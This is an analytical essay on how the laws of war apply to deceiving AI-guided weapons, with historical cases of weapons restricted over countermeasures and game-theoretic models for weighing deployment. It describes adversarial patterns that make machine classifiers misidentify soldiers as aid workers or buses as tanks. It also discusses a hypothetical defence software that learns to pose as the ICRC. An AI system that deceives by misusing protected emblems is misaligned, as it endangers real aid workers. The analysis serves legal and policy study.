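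Kwik's test may also cover too much. During the Normandy landings, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over several inhabited areas to draw German troops away from the beaches. Corn cites this as a famous deception, and lawyers generally treat such operations as ruses. Yet the Allies could presumably foresee that German fire might hit people living nearby. Kwik limits the test to countermeasures designed for AI, reasoning that a deployer may not be able to detect them, but a good dummy can be just as hard to detect. It would be odd to treat someone who uses a computed pattern as an attacker, but not someone who uses an inflatable tank with the same foreseeable result.

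Foreseeability also cannot always settle who is responsible. Kwik describes an intruder drone that joins an enemy swarm and sends it false messages. The drones react to one another, so neither side may be able to predict what the swarm will do. If the opponent instead poisons a chatbot that advises officers on targets, an officer still makes the final choice, and the legal assessment would have to include whether following the advice was reasonable. Boothby adds the case of an automatic defence that diverts an AI-guided weapon towards civilians, where no person may have chosen the victims. He hopes a new research project led by Kwik, on how the law regulates defences against military AI, will clarify some of these cases.

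### When a machine reads a soldier as an aid worker

Suppose a soldier wears patterned sunglasses that make a sentry gun classify the wearer as an ICRC worker. The gun holds fire and the soldier walks past. Whether this is perfidy depends first on what the soldier does next, because Article 37 covers only killing, injuring or capturing an enemy. Getting past the gun is not covered, and blowing up an unmanned gun probably isn't either, but shooting the gun's crew might be.

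It is also unclear whether anyone was deceived in the legal sense. Perfidy involves inviting an adversary's confidence, and Kwik prefers to read "adversary" as a human being, because a machine runs its program and has no confidence to betray. On this reading, the sunglasses are not perfidious if the gun acts alone, but are more likely to be perfidious if an operator sees the label "ICRC" on a screen and calls off the shot. The other reading treats the gun as an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the gun deceives the owner.

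Kwik's reading fits the wording of Article 37 better but serves its purpose less well. The ban on perfidy protects real aid workers by keeping soldiers willing to spare them. If opponents repeatedly get past a gun by tricking it into detecting aid workers, the deployer may reprogram it to ignore that label, which will endanger real aid workers whether or not a human operator was fooled.

The soldier's intent is also uncertain, because an opponent often can't find out which label its pattern produces. Intent to abuse protected status would be hard to prove unless the opponent had designed the pattern to produce the label "ICRC".

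Stricter rules apply to the red cross and other protective emblems. Kwik and Wiese, in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), consider software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error that posing as the ICRC deters attacks. They conclude that this would violate Article 38 even if the operators never intended the deception and it fooled only another machine, because the ban on misusing emblems is absolute. Posing as an ordinary civilian network would be closer to camouflage, and unlawful mainly if it helped to kill, injure or capture someone.

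This reasoning doesn't settle the case of the sunglasses, because they display no emblem that a person could recognise, and the label exists only in the gun's software. Kwik and Wiese note that lawyers already disagree about whether an internet address or hidden data can count as a protected sign. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem with a certificate that software can check, which would be much harder to imitate.

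An enemy might also make a system detect imaginary civilians so that an attack seems disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilian in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could argue that it is.

### Monitoring and suspending a weapon

The deployer has to keep checking that its weapon is still reliable enough to use, regardless of who counts as the attacker. Kwik limits this duty to countermeasures that the deployer can foresee and identify. A crew can't be expected to spot an invisible pattern on a figurine, but it can notice that a previously reliable gun has shot three people carrying shopping. It should then switch the gun off before it knows the cause, because a malfunction and an enemy trick are equally dangerous to civilians.

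A drone without a radio link can't be switched off in flight, so its deployer has to take precautions before launch, mainly by limiting where and when it may attack and what it may target. Because drones with the same software can fail together, the deployer may also have to ground the whole fleet.

The choice of target affects how much harm a deception can do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes limiting them to objects that are military by nature. A tank remains a military target wherever it goes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The limit would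 prevent mistakes about an object's current use, but a weapon restricted to tanks could still fire at a bus if a deceptive pattern made it classify the bus as a tank.

### Legal review after a software change

Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States is not bound by it, but US policy requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category.

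In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, McKee and Colclough, consider how legal review works against an opponent who keeps changing its deceptions. Participants at a May 2025 symposium discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Troops might need new software within hours. But under Army rules, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office has to review the weapon again.

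It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change. Software retrained to recognise tanks with tyres on them has the same intended use, but its effects may differ. Suppose the old version mistook 1 in 200 farm trailers for a tank and the new one mistakes 12 in 200, because many trailers carry tyres. That increase is a strong reason for a new review, even though the developers changed only the training pictures. If the error rate on civilian vehicles stayed the same, a short check might be enough. Lawyers can only tell which review is needed if someone has tested the update on civilian vehicles as well as on tanks.

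McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a basic system and commanders in the war zone approve later modifications. They also propose a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them. Local reviewers would be quicker, but they would work beside the commanders who want the update, and they may know less about machine learning than a central office.

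How urgently a weapon needs fixing also depends on the mistake. If tyres make it miss tanks, the deployer loses some targets while waiting for a legal review. If a pattern makes it shoot civilians, the deployer can suspend it until the review is finished, so the need for a quick fix doesn't justify skipping the review.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law. The text is not binding, but it weakens Jensen's 2020 observation that states had not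 accepted such a requirement. Russia still wants each state to decide what form the control should take, as its delegate said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The text is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon reached its decision, matters particularly after a deception, because without records of that process investigators would struggle to tell whether an enemy pattern or a software fault caused the error, or to infer what the opponent intended. When the group's chair presented the elements, he listed measures on responsibility and accountability but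 did not mention dividing responsibility between a deployer and an opponent who deceives its weapon.

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon could also affect legal reviews. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this might include a distant sensor or data-processing program merely because it can feed information to a weapon. Such components might then need review under Article 36. Reviewing them would help a deployer worried about deception, since an opponent can mislead a weapon through any sensor that supplies it, but it would require many more reviews.

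The convention's review conference in November did not open treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and the convention decides by consensus. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Existing law still applies, and its answer to the case of the patterned bags is unsettled.

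## Weapons withheld, restricted or withdrawn because of countermeasures

A deployer has to decide beforehand whether to use a weapon that an enemy might deceive, jam or copy. Armed forces made such decisions long before machine learning. They restricted some weapons so that the enemy would not learn how to beat them, and held others back because they doubted that the weapons would work or feared what they might hit. Four American examples are a torpedo, an artillery fuze, a missile defence system and a munition that searched for its own targets. All four had to detect or recognise a target without a person's help, though none used a learned model. An enemy who knew what they detected could try to hide or imitate it.

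### A torpedo that a quiet submarine could escape

The Mk 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, steered by sound. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, describes the torpedo's four underwater microphones, one each on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked some of the sound reaching the microphone on the far side, so a submarine to the left sounded louder in the left microphone. A circuit compared the two signals and turned the rudder towards the louder one. The top and bottom microphones controlled depth in the same way. The torpedo mainly followed cavitation, the noise of bubbles that form and collapse around a fast-turning propeller.

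Because the torpedo steered by sound, a submarine could have escaped it by shutting down its motors, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Magnetic Mine*, a reposted book extract. Commanders needed no new equipment to do this, but they had to know how the torpedo steered. Instead, they dived as fast as they could when an aircraft found them, which made their propellers louder.

Bell Telephone Laboratories alone made 192 test runs in the water in 1942, so the Allies had good reason to trust the torpedo against a noisy submarine. They were less sure how long submarines would stay noisy, and they expected the Germans to work out the secret within months. They planned to make the torpedo only until the end of 1943 and called it a mine to hide what it was. They also forbade crews to drop it on a submerged submarine while others were on the surface nearby, presumably because sailors on deck might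 see the attack and report it. The rule prevented fewer attacks than it might have, because Allied aircraft could by then force even a group of submarines to dive before attacking them.

Another restriction was for safety rather than secrecy. Aircraft did not drop the torpedo when hunting submarines alongside surface ships, in case it attacked the ships. The torpedo also stopped homing if it rose above a depth of about 40 feet. Despite these precautions, one torpedo chased the British aircraft carrier Biter.

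The secret lasted until the end of the war, and the torpedo sank 37 submarines. Weapons and Warfare gives it a sinking rate of nearly 20 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for depth charges. The comparison may overstate the torpedo's advantage, because the rules barred crews from using it in some conditions. If both sources are right, the Allies used it only about 190 times in two years, although the manufacturer had delivered 500 by the month of the first sinking. A shortage of targets may explain part of this low use.

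Germany's own homing torpedo, the T-5, lost its advantage much sooner. U-boats first used it in September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. ibiblio's *Aircraft Defeat U-Boats Attempted Come-Back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, a chapter of a US Navy study, reports that the U-boats sank six merchant ships and three escorts in that battle but had very little success with the new torpedo in October. Within 16 days of the T-5's appearance, the Allies had introduced the Foxer, a noisemaker that ships towed to set off the torpedoes early. They responded quickly because they had been developing a homing torpedo themselves and had already thought about how to counter one.

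The Foxer was only partly responsible for the Allies' success. In October the Allies also routed convoys around the U-boats, escorts changed how they approached a submarine, and aircraft sank 17 of the 22 U-boats destroyed in the northern Atlantic. The T-5 could still be effective, since an acoustic torpedo sank the British warship Woodpecker the following February.

Captured documents show that German U-boat crews also greatly overestimated the damage from the September attacks. This probably encouraged the larger offensive in October, which brought heavier losses. Some torpedoes exploded in ships' wakes, a fault the Germans apparently did not know about. A submerged crew can hear an explosion without knowing whether it sank anything. A military that deploys drones without a radio link has much the same difficulty knowing whether they hit their targets.

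Countermeasures against AI-guided weapons could come as quickly as the Allied response did, because developers often start from the same published detection models. An opponent that has trained a similar detector for its own drones may know how to deceive the deployer's detector before it is fielded.

### A fuze that the enemy must not recover

The proximity fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell that made the shell explode near an aircraft. Without it, gunners needed a direct hit or a carefully timed fuze. According to the naval weapons website NavWeaps, the cruiser Cleveland destroyed three target drones with five shells in one American test. The squadron that supplied the drones had never lost one to gunfire before, and it refused to send any more. On 5 January 1943, the cruiser Helena used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese dive bomber near Guadalcanal.

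American air force leaders feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against their bombers. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the joint British and American war effort, banned its use anywhere the enemy could recover one and work out its design. The fuze could still be fired at aircraft over the Pacific, because duds sank in the ocean.

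In 1939 the British worked out how to counter Germany's magnetic mines after recovering a single one. According to Weapons and Warfare, a German aircraft dropped the mine in shallow water, and the falling tide left it in the mud beside a British base. Engineers took it apart and learned how it worked. The navy then made its ships non-magnetic by dragging electric cables over their hulls, which took about half an hour and had to be repeated every six months.

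The ban on the fuze depended on who would recover the duds, so it allowed some use over land. *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge* (Ross, 2013) is an American veteran's account. According to Ross, gunners used the fuze from June 1944 against V-1 flying bombs aimed at England, where the duds fell on friendly ground or into the sea. By the end of the year the Allies were also using it against German soldiers. Ross quotes General George Patton, who wrote that American forces fired it at troops near Echternach, in Luxembourg, on the night of 25 December.

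The Germans may have captured some fuzes in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, according to Flight Journal. In February 1945 American intelligence estimated that Germany would need at least six months to produce a copy. On that estimate, a fuze captured in December could not have led to German production before June, and Germany surrendered in May. By the time the Allies relaxed the ban, copying was a much smaller danger than in 1943. But the estimate came after Patton's troops had used the fuze, so it can't by itself explain why the Allies allowed them to.

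The estimate also covered only copying the fuze, and defeating it was much easier. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, a page on a hobby history site, says that an American researcher named Salisbury needed only two weeks to build a transmitter that set off the shells about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime weapons research, kept this result even more secret than the fuze. He believed the armed forces would never use the fuze if they knew how easily an enemy could defeat it.

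A hobby site is weak evidence for this story, particularly for Bush's motives. If the story is right, commanders sent the fuze into battle without knowing its main weakness. Bush may have judged the fuze's value correctly, but the secrecy kept commanders from preparing for its failure, for instance by keeping timed fuzes ready in case the new ones began to explode early.

Modern attack drones could hardly meet the Combined Chiefs' rule, because some will crash behind enemy lines. The six-month estimate is not very reassuring either, because an opponent who can read a captured recognition model can benefit from it without manufacturing the drone.

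### Missile defence and the decoy question

In September 2000 the United States put off deploying a national missile defence. Under the plan, satellites would detect a launch, radar would track the warhead, and interceptors based in Alaska would hit and destroy it. President Clinton, in *Remarks by President Bill Clinton On National Missile Defense*, called the technology promising but said the system as a whole was not yet proven.

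The military had carried out only 3 of 19 planned intercept tests. The first hit its target in October 1999, and the other two, in January and July 2000, failed for different reasons. One hit in three tests is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Nobody had yet tested the interceptor's booster rocket.

Clinton also raised the question of countermeasures that would make the system hit the wrong object. Balloons are a particular problem in space because there is no air to slow them much more than the heavier warhead, so the two travel together. If a missile releases nine balloons that look exactly like its warhead, and the defence fires four interceptors at four of the ten objects, picked at random, the chance of destroying the warhead is 40 per cent even if no interceptor misses.

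Pentagon officials had largely dismissed critics who warned about such decoys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Shelves Missile Defense*. The president supported the critics in his speech but did not blame decoys for either failed test. The Arms Control Association also described realistic decoys as an unresolved question. The decision therefore reflected a fear of decoys, although the tests had failed at the more basic task of hitting a target.

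Diplomacy also mattered, because deployment would have required the United States to change or leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that barred national missile defences. Parts of the system would have stood on the territory of NATO allies, who wanted to preserve the treaty. Clinton's experts expected the system to be ready in about 2006 or 2007, whether he approved it then or the next president did so a year later. Waiting therefore had little downside, which is seldom true for commanders in the middle of a war.

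The White House's *National Missile Defense* (2000), a fact sheet issued the same day, called the programme promising and affordable enough to continue, but said there was too little technical and operational information to go further. *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blamed the delay on a lack of political will rather than any unexpected or unavoidable technical problem. It also pointed out that Clinton had signed a 1999 law committing the country to deploy a system as soon as technologically possible. A president who considered the threat urgent could perhaps have started construction while testing continued. But the law made deployment depend on the technology, and one hit in three tests did little to settle whether it was ready.

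Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, took the United States out of the treaty in 2002, and the military installed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. The deferral therefore affected when the system was deployed more than whether it was. The later deployment doesn't prove that anyone had solved the decoy problem, because a president may choose to deploy a defence that might not work rather than have none.

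### A search munition and the link that might have saved it

The US military developed LOCAAS after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fired and then drove away to hide. It could fly up to 70 miles before starting its search. If the search area were closer, it would have more fuel left and could search more ground, which added to defence leaders' fear of unintended engagements.

Work's paper for CNAS connects this fear to a Pentagon rule that a weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. The reason for the rule is that a commander may know that a road is clear of civilian lorries at noon, but not that it will still be clear at one o'clock. A data link would have let an operator decide whether the munition should continue, but it would also have raised the cost and introduced new vulnerabilities. The military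 never fielded the weapon.

Work doesn't specify the vulnerabilities, but jamming is an obvious one. Suppose a deployer launches 100 munitions and the opponent jams the links of 40. If those 40 abort, the opponent has stopped them without hiding any launchers. If they attack anyway, nobody checks their targets, so the original fear still applies to those 40. The link would have made LOCAAS safer only if the deployer was willing to lose munitions to jamming.

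The countermeasure thus affected the decision indirectly by making the remedy less attractive. How much that mattered is unclear. Work gives no error rate and does not say which officials made the decision or when. The link's cost may have mattered more than its vulnerability. Work also uses the case to argue that the Pentagon is cautious, citing it as proof that the US military gives up weapons it considers too risky.

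In the early 1980s the United States did field a similar weapon for use at sea, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile. It flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The open sea has fewer misleading objects than a road network, but neutral merchant ships sail there too. This version was never used in combat, so its record doesn't show whether it would have distinguished them from enemy ships.

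### Failure, fear and surprise

The four decisions rested on different reasons and on very different evidence about countermeasures.

| Weapon | Decision | Main reasons | What was known about the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 24 torpedo | Restricted from 1943 | Value of surprise | A quiet submarine could escape it |
| Proximity fuze | Kept out of the enemy's reach until late 1944 | Value of surprise, fear of copying | A test reportedly set off shells early, but Bush hid the result |
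| National missile defence | Deferred in 2000 | Failed tests, doubts about decoys, diplomacy | Effect of realistic decoys unresolved |
| LOCAAS | Never fielded | Fear of unintended engagements | A data link would add vulnerabilities |

Of the four decisions, only the one on missile defence was based partly on measured failures, and nobody attributed those failures to a countermeasure. The best measurement of a countermeasure was Salisbury's test of the fuze. Bush reportedly hid the test because it might have stopped the deployment. Nothing in the four cases suggests that decision-makers compared the weapon's success rate with and without the countermeasure. Deployers of AI-guided weapons can make that comparison more easily, at least in digital tests, because they can run the same recognition model on thousands of pictures with and without a countermeasure pattern.

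How a deployer uses a weapon also depends on the reason for restraint. A deployer trying to preserve surprise uses the weapon rarely and where the enemy can learn little, while one who fears failure needs to try it often, where mistakes do little harm, and study the results. The Mk 24's restrictions may have protected its secret, but they also meant fewer attacks, so the Allies would have taken longer to notice if submarine commanders had learned to stop their motors.

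None of the four decisions was to withdraw a weapon from service after an enemy had defeated it. The Allies came closest to planning for that with the Mk 24, when they chose a date to end production before they knew whether the Germans would respond. Germany kept using the T-5 after the Foxer appeared, which was reasonable as long as the torpedo still sank some escorts.

A deployer can also respond to an attack by updating the weapon's software, but only if someone notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues write that, once someone has detected an adversarial attack, updating a model to resist that particular example is often trivial. A deployer could suspend a drone for a few days and return it to service with a new model, whereas a navy in 1943 might have needed a new torpedo.

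### Decisions that leave little record

These cases probably make caution look more common than it was. A president who declines to deploy a weapon announces the decision in a speech, while a commander who goes ahead despite a known countermeasure may leave no record of having considered it. If Bush's secret had lasted, historians would know only that the Allies restricted the fuze, not that they also sent it into battle with a known weakness.

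In a hypothetical example, commanders make 100 decisions about whether to deploy weapons with known countermeasures. They decline in 10 cases and deploy in 90. Historians later find records of 8 of the refusals but only 9 of the deployments. Refusals then make up 47 per cent of the known cases, although they were only 10 per cent of the decisions.

Outcomes also affect which cases get recorded. The Mk 24 makes a good story because the torpedo stayed secret and sank submarines. A restriction that only wasted opportunities would attract less attention, and so would a unit that quietly stopped using a drone because it kept missing. In a current war, publishing such a failure would also reveal to the opponent which countermeasure was working.

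Decisions to withhold or restrict a weapon are hard to judge even when the records survive, since nobody knows what LOCAAS would have hit or how soon the Germans would have learned to stop their motors. The T-5 is more informative because Germany deployed it, so historians can compare what German crews believed they had sunk with the ships the Allies actually lost.

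## How a commander can weigh countermeasures before deploying

Before an operation, a commander can ask five questions and use simple arithmetic to compare a weapon's likely results with and without a countermeasure. Some of the numbers will be guesses, but the arithmetic shows which guesses would change the decision.

### Five questions before launch

Robert Work's paper for CNAS proposes seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions. One requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to have sufficient information about its expected performance, the doctrine for using it, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Another requires commanders to act on evidence that a weapon may not be performing as expected, and requires an investigation of any unintended engagement against non-combatants. Work lists hacking and spoofing among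 the possible causes. These principles are a former official's proposals, not US policy, and the one on information does not mention countermeasures. But a weapon's performance depends on what the opponent does to it, so a commander who knows only how it performs against an unprepared enemy does not have sufficient information.

Official doctrine is less helpful. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon has not published the text, so outsiders cannot check whether it tells commanders how to allow for deception.

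*Which countermeasures does the opponent have, and how likely is it to use them?* In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) starts a risk assessment with the attacker's options, then considers which defences exist and how well they work. Military practice has long differed from doctrine on how to judge an enemy's options. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) wrote that under US doctrine, commanders should choose the most promising course of action given what the enemy is able to do. Rector found in a later US Army monograph that plans often rested instead on a prediction of what the enemy would do.

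Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. An opponent may save its best countermeasure for a major battle, so a month of skirmishes without it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The test report should show how the weapon performs under each countermeasure, with separate figures for missed targets and attacks on the wrong object.

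*What are the consequences of a wrong strike?* Hitting an empty barn only wastes a munition, while hitting a bus kills civilians and may also turn the local population against the deployer.

*What would the commander do instead?* The alternative could be another weapon, a piloted drone, or waiting.

*Would anyone notice a failure in time?* Suppose a deployer sends out ten drones a day, and a new countermeasure raises the share of wrong strikes from 1 to 8 per cent. If the deployer takes 30 days to notice, the drones will make about 24 wrong strikes in that time instead of 3. If the deployer notices in two days, the drones will make only one or two.

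### Comparing two weapons

In an invented example, a commander can use weapon A, a drone that selects its own targets, or weapon B, an older munition that hits less often but is unaffected by the opponent's countermeasure.

| Weapon | Hits the intended target | Strikes something else |
|---|---|---|
| A, no countermeasure | 80% | 1% |
| A, with the countermeasure | 30% | 8% |
| B, with or without it | 50% | 1% |

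To compare them, the commander has to decide how many hits it would take to make up for one wrong strike. If that weight is k, each weapon's score per engagement is:

score = chance of a hit − k × chance of a wrong strike

With a weight of 5, A scores 0.80 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.75 without the countermeasure and 0.30 − 5 × 0.08 = −0.10 with it. B scores 0.45 either way. A's average score is 0.75 − 0.85q, where q is the chance that the opponent uses the countermeasure. This is higher than B's score when q is below 0.30/0.85, or about 35 per cent.

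With a weight of 20, A scores 0.60 without the countermeasure and −1.30 with it, and B scores 0.30. A is then better only if q is below about 16 per cent. For any weight k, A is better only if q is below 0.30 / (0.50 + 0.07k).

| One wrong strike weighs as much as | A is better while the chance of the countermeasure is below |
|---|---|
| 1 hit | 53% |
| 5 hits | 35% |
| 20 hits | 16% |
| 100 hits | 4% |

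A commander who thinks the chance is between 20 and 30 per cent doesn't need a better estimate if the weight is 5 or 20, because A is the better choice across that whole range at a weight of 5, and B is at a weight of 20. The commander needs a better estimate only if the range has values on both sides of the limit.

The test results are uncertain too. If A's rate of wrong strikes under the countermeasure could be 16 per cent instead of 8, the limit falls from 35 to 24 per cent at a weight of 5, and from 16 to 9 per cent at a weight of 20. A cautious commander would use the upper bound on the error rate from the trials rather than the observed rate.

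Checking for the countermeasure first may be worthwhile. If q is 20 per cent and the weight is 5, a commander who always uses A scores 0.58 on average. One who knew each time whether the countermeasure was present could use B when it was and A otherwise, and would average 0.69. A scouting flight that provides this knowledge is therefore worth up to 0.11 of a hit per engagement. A commander might give up less than that by photographing a few lorries to see whether they have a new pattern.

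An untested countermeasure has no row in the table, but the commander can still work out how often A would have to strike the wrong thing for B to be the better choice. Suppose intelligence puts the chance of an unknown countermeasure at 10 per cent, and the commander assumes as a worst case that A would hit no real targets against it. With a weight of 5, A would still be the better choice unless it struck the wrong thing in more than 45 per cent of engagements. With a weight of 20, 12 per cent would be enough to make B better. It is easier to judge whether a weapon might go wrong that often than to guess an exact rate.

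A commander who plans strictly around what the enemy is able to do would choose B whatever the odds, because its worst score is 0.45 and A's is −0.10. Haywood called this doctrine conservative and argued that game theory can measure the risk of departing from it. With a weight of 5, using A instead of B gains 0.30 per engagement if the countermeasure is absent and loses 0.55 if it is present. Such choices can be hard to judge even afterwards. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* reports that facts revealed long after Haywood wrote change how one of his examples from the Second World War is understood.

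### Why the law comes first

No score can make an unlawful attack lawful. In the formula, enough hits can offset any number of civilian deaths, and a commander who wants to use A can always give those deaths a lower weight. But the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks no matter how many tanks they destroy, and it requires the commander to judge proportionality for each attack rather than on average across a campaign.

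Suppose the countermeasure appears in 20 per cent of engagements across the front, so that A is the better weapon at a weight of 5. A scout then reports the countermeasure on vehicles parked beside a market. The chance of meeting it there is close to 100 per cent, so the average for the front no longer matters. If A might well fire into the market, the commander can't use it there, even if it has done well everywhere else.

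The commander should therefore rule out the unlawful options first and compare only those that remain. Under Work's principles, people are responsible for these legal judgements and may not pass that responsibility to a machine. The commander should not leave the judgements to a formula either.

A commander can always hold fire, which scores zero if waiting does no harm. If the countermeasure is certain to be present, A scores −0.10, which is worse than holding fire.

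### When the opponent responds

The opponent chooses q, which we have so far treated as fixed. Its choice depends partly on how often it expects to meet weapon A.

Suppose the countermeasure costs the opponent 0.17 per engagement, measured in the same units as a hit. With a weight of 5, it lowers A's score by 0.85, from 0.75 to −0.10. If every loss to the deployer is an equal gain to the opponent, the countermeasure saves the opponent 0.85 whenever it meets A and nothing when it meets B. If the deployer uses A in a share p of engagements, the countermeasure pays when:

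0.85 × p > 0.17, or p > 20 per cent

The deployer's best result is just below this threshold.

| Share of engagements in which the deployer uses A | Does the countermeasure pay? | Deployer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 0.45 |
| 19% | No | 0.51 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.18 |
| 100% | Yes | −0.10 |

A commander who switched entirely to A based only on its excellent early results would end up worse off than one who had never bought it.

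The score of 0.51 depends on the opponent seeing that the deployer is holding back and expecting it to keep doing so. In what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) analyses drones and tanks this way, with each side allowing for the other's best reply. In *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (2026), the defender moves first by committing to a mixture of decoys and false signals, and the attacker responds to what it perceives.

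In battle, neither side may be able to see the other's plan before choosing its own. If so, the only stable outcome is for the deployer to use A in 20 per cent of engagements and the opponent to use the countermeasure in about 35 per cent. The deployer then averages 0.45, the same as it would get from B alone, so the opponent's option to use the countermeasure has cancelled all of A's advantage.

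The threshold also depends on what the opponent values. Of the 0.85, lost hits account for 0.50 and extra wrong strikes for 0.35. An opponent that doesn't care about the wrong strikes gains 0.50, so the countermeasure is worth using once A's share exceeds 34 per cent. If the wrong strikes would kill the opponent's own civilians, and it minds their deaths as much as the deployer does, it gains 0.15, which is too little to justify the countermeasure even if the deployer uses A every time.

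The cost of a countermeasure per engagement can also change over a war, because some countermeasures, such as painting a lorry, last for many engagements. If the paint costs 1.7 and the lorry faces ten engagements, the cost is 0.17 per engagement, as in the example. If the lorry faces 50, the cost falls to 0.034 per engagement and the threshold falls to 4 per cent. Restraint that deters a countermeasure needing fresh effort every time, such as smoke, may therefore do nothing to deter a one-time measure such as paint.

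The threshold applies separately to each kind of target the opponent can distinguish. Suppose the deployer uses A in only 15 per cent of all engagements but in every attack on a missile launcher. The opponent then has a very good reason to disguise its launchers and none to disguise its lorries.

### The cost of revealing a weapon

Using a weapon gives the opponent a chance to study it, through wreckage, video, or just a list of what it hit. If that leads to a countermeasure, the weapon will hit fewer targets later. In a 1979 article, Axelrod compared new weapons with cracked codes and double agents, since using any of them risks exposing them, and asked when to take that risk. His answer was to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

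Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this idea to secret ways of breaking into computers. In their model, S is the chance that such a resource still works in the next period if its owner uses it now, and P is the chance that it still works if the owner doesn't. F is the chance that the stakes reach the owner's threshold in a given period, G is the average gain when they do, and β discounts the future. The value V of owning the resource is then:

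V = F · (G + β·S·V) + (1 − F) · β·P·V

The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, and the second covers periods in which it waits. Solving for V gives:

V = F·G / [1 − β·P + F·β·(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes in each period, from 1 to 6, with β at 0.9, P at 0.8 and S at 0.4. An owner who uses the resource every time gets a value of 5.47. The best policy is to wait for a 3 or higher, which raises the value to 5.77, but waiting for a 6 lowers it to 2.94. If P is 0.1 and S is 0.05, the owner should use the resource at once, because it will probably stop working even if it isn't used.

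Rare but very important occasions make waiting more attractive. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the other numbers unchanged, the best policy is to skip the lowest three.

For an AI-guided drone, S is low because some drones will crash where the opponent can recover them, which favours waiting. But P is also low, because the opponent may discover the same weakness in its own drones or start using a new camouflage for other reasons, and this favours early use. Waiting also means leaving some targets alone in the meantime.

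Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so they judged that it would not stay usable for long. It was also well hidden and escaped detection for 17 months. Under the model, both qualities favor prompt use, which is apparently what happened. However, they estimated these qualities after the event, so the case is more an illustration of the model than a test of it.

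*Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin, offers an alternative that needs fewer hard-to-measure quantities than Axelrod and Iliev's original model. The original model's reliance on such quantities is a serious weakness for a commander. Axelrod and Iliev could cite an average of 312 days for attacks that exploit unknown software flaws, but a commander would have to guess how long a recognition model will keep working once the opponent has seen it in action.

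In the model, each use carries a fixed risk of exposure, whatever the owner did before, whereas the usage threshold assumes that the opponent already knows the countermeasure and decides whether it is worth using. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, combines elements of both in a repeated game in which acting on secret information too often leads to detection. Wang illustrates this with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers ration their use of German secrets so that the Germans don't become suspicious.

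Golany, Kress and colleagues (2011), in *Resource Allocation in an Asymmetric Technology Race with Temporary Advantages*, model the opponent's effort to develop a countermeasure. A new weapon does damage at a rate d until the countermeasure is ready. In a simple version, if the opponent spends x, development takes 1/(a·x) on average, where a measures how much speed each unit of money buys. The opponent's total cost is therefore:

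x + d / (a·x)

It is smallest when x = √(d/a). If the deployer uses its weapon four times as intensively, d is four times as large, so the opponent spends twice as much and has the countermeasure in half the time. The total damage before the countermeasure arrives only doubles. Heavy use may still be right in a battle that will decide the war, but in a long war each extra attack shortens the advantage.

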